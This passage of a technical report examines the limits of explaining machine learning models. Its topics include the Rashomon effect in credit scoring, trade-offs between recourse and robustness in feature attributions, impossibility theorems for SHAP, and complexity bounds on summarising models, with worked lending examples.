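One of her examples comes from Bruce Hoadley's published comment on Breiman's paper. Hoadley designed credit scoring models at Fair, Isaac (now FICO). His models with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics all performed equally well on test data, and a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. Rudin found something similar when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, where boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression.

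These examples and the FICO results make a good case that a simple model can match a complex one on noisy tabular data. The claim is much weaker without those conditions, because a dataset can have many good models that are all complicated. The image classifiers that D'Amour and his colleagues retrained are a likely example, since a model that fits on an index card could hardly match their accuracy. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate image and language tasks, which she classes as non-noisy. She suggests that the Rashomon effect is weaker there, but it is not absent, so it can occur alongside a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

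Language also doesn't fit well in the non-noisy category. Many different words could follow "She opened the", so the next word is random given the text before it, which is how Rudin defines a noisy problem. Large neural networks are still the best at predicting it. Noise does not ensure that a simple model will be as accurate as a complex one if no simple class comes close to the complex class.

### Language models built to be interpretable

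Researchers have recently tried to make large language models readable instead of replacing them with small ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained to be interpretable. Before the model outputs a word, its internal representation passes through a layer made up of human-readable concepts and a part for information those concepts miss. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept raised or lowered it. To train this layer, the researchers had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them.

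Steerling-8B's developers trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power and report that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as scale increases. They also report that Steerling-8B's benchmark scores were within roughly 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The first comparison is more informative because the second mixes the effect of the concept layer with that of less training.

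Even if the results hold up, they don't extend Rudin's claim about simplicity to language. Steerling-8B has about eight billion parameters. A user can see which concepts contributed to a word but can't trace by hand how the network identified those concepts. The results suggest that a language model can become easier to inspect with a modest loss of performance, but they don't show whether a much smaller model could be as accurate.

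### Several simple models with different stories

Several simple models are accurate on the FICO data, and they imply different explanations of what predicts default. The additive model scores each feature independently of the others, while the seven-leaf tree uses combinations of features.

Two features have opposite orders of importance in the two-layer model and logistic regression. Scrambling the number of recent credit inquiries raises the two-layer model's loss by 8 percent, while scrambling NetFractionRevolvingBurden has no effect. For logistic regression, the increases are 2 and 23 percent, respectively. Both models are far easier to read than a neural network, but no stable and complete ranking of the features can be faithful to both.

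Restricting the class to simple models can remove disagreement between explanations when there is no noise. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from an exact linear formula with four features and trained several complex models that all had low error. The average size of the SHAP values was larger for credit utilization than for delinquencies in a random forest (24 versus 22.4), but smaller in a convolutional neural network (22.6 versus 25.4). Among linear models, only the original formula fits perfectly, and all those with error close enough to zero rank utilization above delinquencies. Real loan data are noisy, and the noise that makes one simple model competitive usually makes others competitive too. For the COMPAS data, Rudin and colleagues show 1,365 good sparse trees.

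They see this mostly as an advantage, because a user can pick a tree that is fairer or agrees better with expert knowledge. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that if people learn how to fool the tree in use, its owner can switch to another good tree without retraining. When the researchers altered inputs to fool the best tree, trees whose predictions on the original data differed more from that tree's tended to remain more accurate.

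A lender could also publish all its good trees, so applicants could see every explanation the data support. But Hsu and colleagues found that this can expose the training data. They trained sets of trees on samples of 100 records and gave a reconstruction program up to 200 trees from each set. The program recovered the records more accurately when the trees differed more. The danger may be smaller for a lender with many more records. Hsu and colleagues also prove that changing a few records barely alters which trees are good, so the full set reveals little about whether any particular person was in a large dataset.

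Publishing a single small tree reveals less and lets the applicant check exactly why it rejected her loan application. She can't tell from that tree whether another, equally small and accurate, would have rejected the application for a different reason or approved it.

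## One fixed classifier: attributions that guide action against attributions that vary smoothly

Suppose the lender publishes one model and never considers another. The conflict that Caraker and colleagues prove requires a second model, so it cannot arise here. But besides a true account of the model, a refused applicant may want to know what to change so that the lender approves her next time. Researchers call the option of making such a change *recourse*.

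Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution can both give every applicant advice that works and change gradually from one applicant to the next. This trade-off can arise even with only one model.

### The two requirements

In this setting, an attribution method for a model $f$ gives each person $x$ a list of numbers $\varphi_f(x)$, one per feature. The person reads the list as a direction in which to change their features, raising those with positive numbers and lowering those with negative ones. They can move a total distance of at most $\delta$, their budget, and may face other limits, such as being unable to change their age.

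Let $T(x)$ be the set of points within reach at which the person gets the outcome she wants. The method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\varphi_f(x) = \gamma\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } y \in T(x) \text{ and some } \gamma > 0.$$

If some change within the budget gives a person the outcome she wants, the attribution has to point towards such a change. Fokkema and colleagues made this requirement easy to meet. If several directions work, the method may pick any of them, and the size of the numbers doesn't matter. If no change within the budget works, the method may output anything. Someone who already has the outcome she wants may get an attribution of zero, meaning no change. The outcome can be an approval, a credit score that rises by a set amount, or a probability that changes by a set percentage.

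The method is *robust* if $\varphi_f(x)$ is continuous in $x$, so that people with almost identical features get almost identical attributions. Unlike stability, robustness compares neighbouring people under the same model. Many researchers also limit how fast the attribution may change. Fokkema and colleagues require only continuity, because proving that even this cannot be achieved gives a stronger result.

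Either property is easy to get alone. An attribution that directs each person to the nearest approved point always gives recourse, and one that is the same for everybody is always continuous.

### A worked example with one feature

For example, a model might use a single feature, $x$, and approve people only when $|x| \ge 1$. Each person can change their value of $x$ by at most 1.

- Someone at $-0.3$ can reach $-1$, which is 0.7 away, but not $1$, which is 1.3 away. Her attribution must be negative, as it must for every refused person to the left of 0.
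- Someone at $0.3$ can reach only $1$, so the attribution must be positive there and for every refused person to the right of 0.
- Someone at exactly 0 can reach either side. Her attribution may be positive or negative but not zero, because staying at 0 leaves her refused.

A continuous function that is negative just left of 0 and positive just right of it must equal zero at 0. Recourse sensitivity allows any value at 0 except zero, so no attribution for this model can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. The example of the ten borrowers had no case of a single model with a trade-off, and this classifier provides one.

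With a budget of 0.5, the conflict disappears. People between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ can no longer reach approval, so the method may output anything for them, including zero. The attribution $\varphi_f(x) = x$ is continuous and points toward approval for everyone who can still reach it.

The conflict also disappears if the budget is at least 2. Every refused person can then reach $1$, so the attribution can point right for all of them and shrink to zero at both approval thresholds. This satisfies the definition but is bad advice for someone at $-0.99$, who needs to move only 0.01 to the left. The conflict therefore holds for budgets of at least 1 but less than 2. Fokkema and colleagues find the same range for a two-dimensional version in which the model approves everyone outside a circle of radius 1 and people can move in any direction.

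Continuity also doesn't guarantee that similar people get similar advice. With a budget of 0.99, $\varphi_f(x) = x$ still meets both requirements. But someone at $-0.01$ can just reach approval by moving left, and someone at $0.01$ by moving right, so they get opposite advice. Their attributions, $-0.01$ and $0.01$, count as close only because both numbers are small.

### Which models have the problem

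The general theorem covers every positive budget $\delta$. This is consistent with the example with 0.5 because the theorem lets the model depend on the budget. For any $\delta$, Fokkema and colleagues construct a continuous model that is flat in the middle and rises on both sides between $\tfrac{3}{4}\delta$ and $\tfrac{7}{8}\delta$ from the middle. People near the middle can then reach the higher level on either side, while people further out can reach it on only one. The theorem requires little else: the person's goal must depend only on the model's output before and after the change, some change in output must satisfy her when keeping the same output would not, and there must be a line segment longer than $\delta$ along which she can move.

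For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for a continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution to exist. We must be able to sort everyone who already has the outcome they want, or can reach it, into three groups, told to move left, move right or stay, so that the advice works for all of them. No member of the left group may be a limit point of the right group, or the other way round, and nobody told to move may be a limit point of the group told to stay. With a budget of 0.5, the people who can't reach approval form a gap between the left and right groups. With a budget of 1 there is no gap, and whichever of these two groups the person at 0 joins, she is a limit point of the other.

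The condition extends to any number of features if people can change only one at a time. Each feature then has two moving groups, one for raising it and one for lowering it, and all the moving groups must be separate from one another.

This makes the conflict more common than the line example suggests, because it can arise even when people don't have to move in opposite directions. For example, a lender might approve anyone with an income score or a savings score of at least 1, where applicants can raise one of the scores by up to 0.5. An applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.1 has to raise her income, one with income 0.1 and savings 0.8 has to raise her savings, and one with 0.8 on both can raise either. We can move from the first applicant to the second in small steps, passing through the third, and everyone along the way has recourse. Somewhere on that path the advice has to switch from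 income to savings. Since only one number in the attribution may be nonzero, a gradual switch would have to pass through zero on both, leaving someone without advice.

### What existing methods do

The theorem applies to every attribution method, so each existing method must fail one of the two requirements for some model. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over randomly nudged copies of the input, is always continuous. Fokkema and colleagues apply it to $f(x) = x^2$ for people who want to raise their score by a set amount. The attribution is $2x$, which points the right way everywhere except at 0, where it is zero even though moving in either direction would raise the score.

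Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along the straight line from a baseline input to a person's input. It is also continuous, but its failures can affect far more people. For the bell-shaped function $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, the attribution is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative for everyone except the person at 0. People who want to lower their score must move away from the centre. Those far enough to the right can do so only by moving further right, but the attribution points them left.

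Counterfactual explanations, which name a nearby input that would get a different decision, guide action but do not vary smoothly. In the circle example, they direct each refused person to the nearest approved point. Moving there always gets the person approved, but the direction jumps at the centre, where every point on the circle is equally near.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested a small picture classifier on 53 greyscale profile pictures they had made. It accepts a picture if there is enough contrast between the person and the background, meaning that the squared difference in their average brightness passes a threshold equivalent to a difference of about 77 grey levels. As on the line, there are two ways to get accepted, since the background can become either darker or lighter than the person.

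For one rejected picture, the slope-based methods and one version of LIME correctly pointed towards a darker background. For another, every method gave all pixels the same value: zero for the slope-based methods, a tiny negative value for SHAP, and a large positive one for a second version of LIME. Changing every pixel by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these attributions would have helped. The slope is zero only if the person and the background are equally bright, so this picture corresponds to the applicant at 0.

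With a single feature, SHAP does worse than the theorem requires. The sum-to-output property makes the attribution equal to the person's score minus the baseline. If the score is $|x| - 1$, people at $-0.5$ and $0.5$ have the same score and therefore the same attribution, but one has to move left and the other right. Any method with the sum-to-output property fails one of them, whether or not it is continuous.

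### Ways around the conflict

Some models avoid this conflict. Fokkema and colleagues prove that when people only want approval and can move freely, attributions can have both properties if the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved points stays inside it. Each refused person then has exactly one nearest approved point, which moves gradually as she does. A linear scoring formula with a cutoff produces a convex region. The approved region on the line is not convex because it consists of two separate pieces. Fokkema and colleagues consider it unworkable in general to use only such simple models, since adding one squared feature can bring the conflict back.

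Another option is to accept the jumps. When people can move freely and want approval, the points with more than one nearest approved point have zero volume, so almost nobody is exactly at one. Fokkema and colleagues reply that a jump affects everyone near it, because they have close neighbours with very different explanations. They still recommend prioritising recourse if one property must be given up, since the purpose of the explanation is to help people change the decision.

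That seems right, and placing the jump carefully can limit the damage. With a budget of 1.5 on the line, everyone between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ can reach approval by moving in either direction. If the advice switches at 0, someone whose true value is $0.01$ but is recorded as $-0.01$ will be told to move left instead of right, and moving left will still get her approved. With a budget of exactly 1, the same error would leave her just short of approval.

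The explanation can also use different features. An instruction to "increase the contrast" works for every rejected picture, including the one with equal brightness, so it does not have to switch. This is possible because the model is a simple function of contrast, though not of the pixels. The user still has to decide whether to darken or lighten the background.

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest that an explanation could list several directions instead of one. Whether this removes the conflict depends on what the list includes. Suppose it includes every direction that works within the budget. On the line with a budget of 1, it then contains only "left" just below 0, only "right" just above 0, and both at 0 itself. Options still appear and disappear suddenly, so the list satisfies only a weaker version of continuity that allows extra options at a single point. A list that gives everyone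 both routes and their lengths does change smoothly. Someone at $0.3$ would learn that approval is 0.7 away on the right and 1.3 away on the left, and could compare both distances with what she can manage. However, this list includes routes that are beyond some people's budgets.

The lender with the income and savings scores could do something similar by reporting, for each score, the share of achievable increases (those up to 0.5) that would lead to approval. An applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.1 would see 60 percent for income and 0 percent for savings. With 0.8 on both, she would see 60 percent for each. Among refused applicants, these shares change gradually because each is calculated separately and they don't have to be combined into one direction. However, an applicant who needs the full increase of 0.5 would see 0 percent, even though that increase would get her approved.

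### One attribution, many models

Attributions with the sum-to-output property failed on the line because they gave the same number to two people who needed opposite advice. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues study a related problem in which one person gets the same number from two models that behave in opposite ways.

In a made-up example, a lender scores people by how many credit accounts they have and approves those who score at least 0.7. The SHAP baseline is the average over five people, who have zero to four accounts.

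| Accounts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under model A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Score under model B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An applicant with two accounts scores 0.6 under either model, and the lender refuses her. Both models have an average score of 0.4, so her SHAP value is 0.2 under both. She would get the loan by opening another account under model A, but by closing one under model B, where opening another would lower her score to 0.2. The SHAP value correctly measures how far her score is above average, but it doesn't show whether opening or closing an account would get her the loan.

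Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general construction. Start with any model, replace its behaviour near the person with something else, and then adjust the model further away until every feature's attribution is back where it was. Three conditions make this possible:

- *The sum-to-output property.* Changes to the model elsewhere can move the baseline, so they can cancel a change nearby.
- *Linearity.* If a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. This allows the adjustment to proceed one feature at a time.
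- *A rich enough model class.* The adjusted models have to belong to the class, as they do with neural networks.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have the first two properties. The third explains why the problem does not arise for simple models. If the score is a straight line $a + bx$, a person's attribution is $b$ times the distance between her value and the average. Unless she is exactly average, the sign of the attribution shows whether raising the feature would raise her score. A line has the same slope everywhere, so a different slope near her cannot be offset by a bend somewhere else.

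### Why this amounts to guessing

Suppose the applicant uses some rule to decide from her SHAP value of 0.2 whether opening an account would help. The rule may involve chance, so let $p$ be the probability that its output is yes. The rule is right with probability $p$ if the lender uses model A and $1 - p$ if the lender uses model B. These probabilities add up to 1, so any rule does as well as a coin flip when averaged over the two models.

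Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in this sense, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to beat random guessing. For any rule that answers yes or no based on the attribution, the lowest rate of correct yes answers and the lowest rate of correct no answers across the models in the class add up to at most 1. The result covers questions about how a model behaves near a given input, whether it relies on a spurious feature, and which changes would provide recourse.

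The theorem concerns the worst models in the class, so it does not imply that half of all conclusions from SHAP are wrong. The models people train may rarely resemble these worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing at such tasks. These results suggest that the theorem is relevant in practice, but how often attributions mislead will depend on the model and the question.

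A plain gradient is the model's slope at the person's own input. It lacks the sum-to-output property, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it reveals the model's behaviour within a small enough neighbourhood of that input. The neighbourhood is smaller when the slope changes faster, and an applicant who needs a large change may have to move well outside it.

Fokkema and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to any attribution method but concerns only recourse and continuity. They point out that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem reaches more general conclusions about model behaviour by covering a narrower class of methods. Its sum-to-output condition excludes the counterfactual methods commonly used for recourse.

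### How this differs from the Rashomon effect

The two problems are easy to confuse because both involve many models. In the Rashomon effect, many models fit the same dataset and can have different attributions, whereas the result of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns models that share an attribution but can behave differently. The alternative models in their result need not be accurate, or even exist. Model B might predict repayment very badly, and it matters only because the applicant cannot rule it out from the number she received.

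The remedies also differ. More data can reduce the number of models that fit about equally well, but it would not help the applicant with two accounts. Even if the data proved that model A was the best, her SHAP value would still be 0.2 and would still be consistent with model B. More information about model A would help her. In the Rashomon case, knowing everything about one model does not show what the other good models do.

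The guessing theorem applies when the reader has to infer the model's behaviour from the attribution. If everyone knew that the lender used model A, the rule "open another account" would always be right for people with two accounts. In the one-feature recourse example, by contrast, no attribution has both properties even though the model is known. That example is therefore the better case for testing the claim that fixing the model removes trade-offs, whether the conflict is between recourse and continuity or between recourse and the sum-to-output property.

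### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run model A can answer the applicant's question by evaluating the model at one account and at three. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general, first deciding exactly what you want to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly at relevant inputs. They prove that enough evaluations give a reliable answer, and report that this simple method can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

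The search takes longer when fewer changes work, and the number of tries needed can rise steeply with the number of features. If 1 percent of the changes an applicant could make would get her approved, about 459 random tries give a 99 percent chance of finding one. Now suppose approval requires each feature to land in a particular tenth of its range. With two features, 1 percent of the changes work. With six, only one in a million does, and the same chance of success takes about 4.6 million tries. A lender can run that many on a fast model, and it can search more cleverly than at random, but brute force eventually becomes impractical as features are added.

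Direct evaluation also doesn't resolve the conflict that Fokkema and colleagues identify. A search will find a working change for the applicant at $0.01$ on the line and another for the applicant at $-0.01$, but the two changes will point in opposite directions.

Another reply assigns attributions to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which trains neural networks to learn such groups, presents its own impossibility results as bleaker than those of Bilodeau and colleagues. It argues that it is unsurprising when a list of numbers fails to capture a very complex model, whereas its own proofs show failures for extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for group attributions.

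The rule that predicts default for borrowers who have high debt and rent illustrates why groups can help. It predicts default for borrower 1. Changing only her debt to "no" lowers the prediction by 1, and so does changing only her renting. Changing both still lowers it by only 1. If each feature gets its own attribution and the attributions add up, they cannot match all three facts, since $1 + 1$ is not $1$. A single attribution of 1 to the pair, counted only when both features are present, matches all of them. But a model in which every feature interacts with every other may need a group that contains them all, and naming that group gives the applicant almost no information.

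## One fixed function too irregular to summarise

An applicant who learns little from attributions might instead ask for a short description of the whole model that is accurate for nearly every applicant. Some models have no such description, even if the lender has only one model and publishes everything about it.

### Counting short descriptions

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no answers and returns "approve" or "refuse". There are $N = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sets of answers. A table with one decision for each set describes the model completely and takes $N$ bits. Since each entry can be either decision, there are $2^N$ possible models.

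Now suppose we accept any description that gives the wrong decision for at most 10 percent of the sets.

1. Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ descriptions have $k$ bits or fewer, and each one specifies a single table.
2. A description is good enough for every table that differs from its own in at most 10 percent of the entries. There are at most $2^{H(0.1)N}$ of these, according to a standard bound that appears in Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. Here $H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$ is the binary entropy, and $H(0.1)$ is about 0.469.
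3. All the descriptions of up to $k$ bits together therefore serve fewer than $2^{k+1+H(0.1)N}$ tables. To serve most of the $2^N$ tables, $k$ must be about $(1-H(0.1))N$, or 557,000 bits.

Slightly shorter descriptions work for almost no tables. Fewer than one in $10^{240}$ can be described in 556,000 bits or fewer. If we fill in the table by tossing a coin for each entry, we will almost certainly get a model that we know completely but can't summarise.

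The same calculation works for other error rates.

| Errors allowed | Bits needed for most tables |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 |
| 1% | About 964,000 |
| 10% | About 557,000 |
| 25% | About 198,000 |
| 40% | About 30,000 |
| 50% | Almost none |

At 50 percent, stating the more common decision is enough. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove a covering result that implies these lengths nearly suffice for every table, so the calculation doesn't exaggerate the difficulty.

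### Functions with a short rule

The conflict disappears if the model approves everyone with at least 11 "yes" answers, because that rule fits in one sentence and is correct for all 1,048,576 entries.

A rule that is short in words may be long in another form. If the model approves people who give an even number of "yes" answers, a decision tree that asks about one answer at a time has to ask all 20 questions, because the decision always depends on the last answer. The exact tree has 1,048,576 leaves, and a tree that always stops after 19 questions is right only half the time.

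In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a decision tree built from simple questions can approximate a fixed yes-or-no function. They prove that if even a slightly nontrivial bound on the tree's depth can be guaranteed in advance, then some constant depth is enough for every distribution of inputs and every level of accuracy. That constant need not be small. For the even-number rule it is 20, a depth that is enough for any function of 20 answers.

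Many functions fall between a clean rule and a random table. If we take the rule that requires 11 "yes" answers and reverse a random 5 percent of its decisions, the sentence stating the original rule is still 95 percent accurate. Correcting the errors takes about 300,000 bits, because we have to list the exceptions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that for individual strings, such as the entries of a table, the curve relating error to description length can take almost any shape within some basic constraints. The figures for most tables therefore don't tell us how well we can summarise a particular one.

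### The complexity gap

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The rule that requires 11 "yes" answers has low complexity because a line or two of code can compute it, while a typical coin-toss table has a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every function. Finding a program that computes a function proves that the function's complexity is at most the length of that program, but failing to find a shorter program doesn't prove that none exists.

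*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a second function that approximates the model, and counts it as interpretable if its complexity is below some limit. Rao's *complexity gap theorem* is that an explanation significantly less complex than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation.

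The theorem is correct, but one differing input may not matter. Suppose a lender follows the 11-answer rule with a single arbitrary exception. Specifying the exception takes about 20 bits, so leaving it out makes the description shorter but wrong for one set of answers in a million. Rao also shows that the worst error is at least the smallest possible difference between two different outputs. For yes-or-no decisions, this means only that at least one decision is wrong. For a score that can be any number, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

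Rao makes a stronger claim: for nearly every random table, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table gets at least 25 percent of the entries wrong. This is false. With 20 inputs, we could store three quarters of the table exactly and use the more common decision for the rest, which takes about 786,000 bits and gets at most 12.5 percent of the entries wrong. Rao's proof multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that a given one succeeds, and wrongly treats the product as tiny. For tables of this size, the argument does work for explanations of up to about 189,000 bits, close to the 198,000 listed in the table above.

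### How explanations grow with the number of features

For models that return a score, Rao assumes that the score can't change too quickly. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. We can divide each feature's range into equal intervals and record one score for each cell of the resulting grid. Keeping every error within 0.1 then takes 5 cells for one feature, 64 for two and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

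Rao concludes that the size of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of features, but the grid only establishes a size that is sufficient, not one that is necessary. For example, if the score is the average of ten features, one short formula replaces the trillion cells. Rao's separate lower bound on error implies only that the required length grows in proportion to the number of features. Even that can't hold for every model, since a constant score can be described with one number however many features there are.

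Another count shows that some models do need exponentially long explanations. If we divide the range of each of the ten features into four, we get $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, cells. We can put either a bump or a dent of height 0.125 in the middle of each cell without breaking the limit on how fast scores may change. Any explanation accurate to within 0.1 reveals which cells have bumps, so most of these models need explanations of about a million bits. This result applies to the most irregular models that the assumption allows, and a lender's model could be very simple and still satisfy the assumption.

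The number of recorded features can also make the problem look harder than it is. Rao shows that if real cases occupy a lower-dimensional part of the feature space, the grid has to cover only that part. For data with 1,000 features that vary along ten underlying dimensions, the exponent in his bound is 10 instead of 1,000.

### Why local explanations can be shorter

A local explanation only has to match the model near one person. It never needs to be longer than a global one, because an explanation that works everywhere also works near that person. In the table with 20 answers, an applicant has 20 neighbours who each differ from her in one answer. Listing the decisions for the applicant and these neighbours takes 21 bits, even if the full table has no pattern.

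For scores that change slowly, Rao bounds the length of a local explanation, and the bound grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks. The argument is sound for small neighbourhoods. If the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, everyone within 0.1 of the applicant has a score within 0.1 of hers, so a single number approximates all their scores. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the area into smaller regions and has a program look up the right number for each. His bound omits the space needed to store those numbers, and that space can again grow exponentially with the number of features.

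A short local explanation may also be of little use, even if it is accurate. Telling an applicant that she and similar applicants all score about 0.6 doesn't show her what to change to get approved.

### Rao's regulatory theorem

Rao uses the complexity gap to argue that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Rao takes unrestricted capabilities to mean that a model can have any complexity, and assumes a fixed limit on the complexity people can understand. Some permitted models exceed this limit, so every understandable explanation of them contains an error.

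This follows from definitions that don't closely match the ordinary meanings of the words. A short program can sort a billion numbers, which is a considerable capability, while the coin-toss table is extremely complex and useless for deciding who should get a loan. The proof also doesn't show that the error is more than negligible. Rao asserts that the error stops being negligible for sufficiently complex models, but his lower bound is the smallest difference between two outputs, which doesn't grow with complexity.

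The counting example supports a narrower claim. If the law permits every possible function, no regulator can guarantee that each one has a short, accurate summary. A regulator could still require such a summary from a particular lender, because that lender's model might have one.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Rao suggests that existing rules, including this one, may already demand the impossible. But Article 13 doesn't obviously require a short copy of the whole model, and the US rule that lenders give their principal reasons doesn't require one either. Rao more usefully recommends that any rule requiring a summary state the summary's maximum length and maximum error. We can then check a proposed summary against the rule, although if nobody finds one that passes, we may be unable to prove that none exists.

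### A limit with four conditions

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, a preprint, add the model's performance to the trade-off. They argue that four conditions can't all hold:

- The model works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can understand its explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They define a completely faithful explanation as one from which a fixed program can calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision. They don't try to define understanding, and assume only that an explanation has to be short for people to understand it.

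For an input $x$ and its correct output $y$, let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability the model gives to $y$. Let $\ell$ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on $x$, and let $C(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Suzuki and Wang prove that

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell+1) \ \ge\ C(y \mid x) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The first term is small when the model performs well. The proof uses the explanation to compress the correct output. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and then needs only about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ more bits to identify $y$. The explanation and those extra bits therefore form a description of $y$, which can't be shorter than the shortest one.

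Suppose the correct output is always the same patternless string of 1,000 bits. A model that has memorised the string gives it a probability close to 1, so the first term is nearly zero. Ignoring the constant, a faithful explanation then needs about 980 bits, because it has to contain almost the whole string. A model that has learned nothing about the string gives all strings of that length equal probability. The first term is then 1,000, and one sentence is a completely faithful explanation.

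A complex environment doesn't always produce this conflict. If the correct output is a fresh series of 1,000 coin tosses each time, each series is usually just as hard to compress. Yet the best possible model gives every series equal probability, and one sentence explains that model completely. Suzuki and Wang point out that complexity can exceed the unavoidable prediction loss by any amount, but not in every environment.

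Their inequality also places no useful limit on explanations of yes-or-no decisions. A short program can always output "approve" or "refuse", so the right-hand side is never large. The inequality is better suited to long outputs such as text and images.

Suzuki and Wang describe two options when a model is too irregular to summarise. One is to give up complete faithfulness and explain only the behaviour that matters for the purpose. The other is to accept a simpler surrogate model that performs less well but has a short, complete explanation. The surrogate has to make the decisions itself, which doesn't reduce accuracy where a simple model already matches the complex one, as on some loan data.

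They conclude that rules for AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. That is stronger than their theorem, which applies only when the environment is complex in their sense. They acknowledge there is little hope of calculating this complexity in practice. Their evidence that it is high for language is that programs wrote poorly until large language models arrived. This suggests high complexity but doesn't establish how short an equally good program could be. The theorem also doesn't show how short an explanation could be if it were allowed a small error, which they leave for future work.

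### Are trained models this irregular?

A model's size doesn't show that it is irregular. Suzuki and Wang calculate that the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 56 billion bits at 8 bits each, and that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the weights would take 14 years. The weights are therefore too long to be a readable explanation, but a much shorter description of the model might exist. For example, a network with billions of parameters could have learned the 11-answer rule.

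Some trained models cannot be as irregular as a typical coin-toss table. A network with 20 inputs, 30 hidden units and one output has 661 parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up 21,152 bits, and together with a short program that runs the network, they describe it exactly. A typical table needs more than 25 times as many bits, even if we allow errors in 10 percent of its entries.

The training data set another upper limit. If a lender trains a model on 10,000 past applicants, with 20 answers and one outcome each, the data take up 210,000 bits. Anyone with the data, the training program and its random seed can recreate the model exactly, if the training is reproducible. The model's complexity therefore can't exceed the combined length of these three, however many parameters it has. For a language model trained on trillions of words, this limit is too high to rule out much.

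Low complexity doesn't guarantee a usable explanation. The 661 parameters would fit on a few pages, but someone who read them all might still not know why the network refused an applicant.

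## A small network with every weight known: several explanations of one model

Someone who understands a model completely may still have to choose between several correct explanations of one decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has late payments or high debt, and an applicant has both. Either alone would have been enough for a refusal.

### Two reasons for one refusal

The rule is $x_1$ OR $x_2$, where $x_1 = 1$ means late payments, $x_2 = 1$ means high debt and an output of 1 means refusal. A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. It is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is sufficient. For the applicant at (1, 1), fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees refusal, because (1, 0) and (1, 1) both give 1. Fixing $x_2 = 1$ does the same. Refusal is not guaranteed if neither feature is fixed, because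 the lender approves applicants at (0, 0). The applicant therefore has two minimal sufficient reasons, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$.

If the lender gives only one reason, the answer is short and true, but an applicant who hears "late payments" and starts paying on time will be refused again because of her debt. An exhaustive answer gives both reasons and is only a few words longer here.

Exhaustive explanations can be much longer. Under the rule that approves anyone with at least 11 "yes" answers out of 20, someone who answers "yes" to everything has 167,960 minimal sufficient reasons for her approval, one for each choice of 11 answers. The phrase "any 11 of your answers" covers them all only because the rule treats the answers alike. A lender could instead choose an arbitrary list of ten-answer combinations and approve anyone who answers "yes" to everything in at least one combination. Most such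 lists have no short summary, for the same reason that most coin-toss tables have none.

A short answer also involves an arbitrary choice between the two reasons. Swapping the two features in the OR rule changes neither the rule nor the applicant's record, but it turns the reason "late payments" into "high debt". A procedure that treats the two features alike therefore can't pick one of them. The same kind of symmetry produced reversals between two models that used the thermometers, but here there is only one model. The lender could adopt a rule of naming the reason that comes first alphabetically. The same record would then always get the same short answer, but the choice would depend on alphabetical order rather than on anything in the model.

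SHAP avoids the choice by giving both features equal attributions. But it would do the same if the lender refused only people with both features, so equal attributions don't show whether one feature was enough for a refusal.

### Circuits and causal alignment

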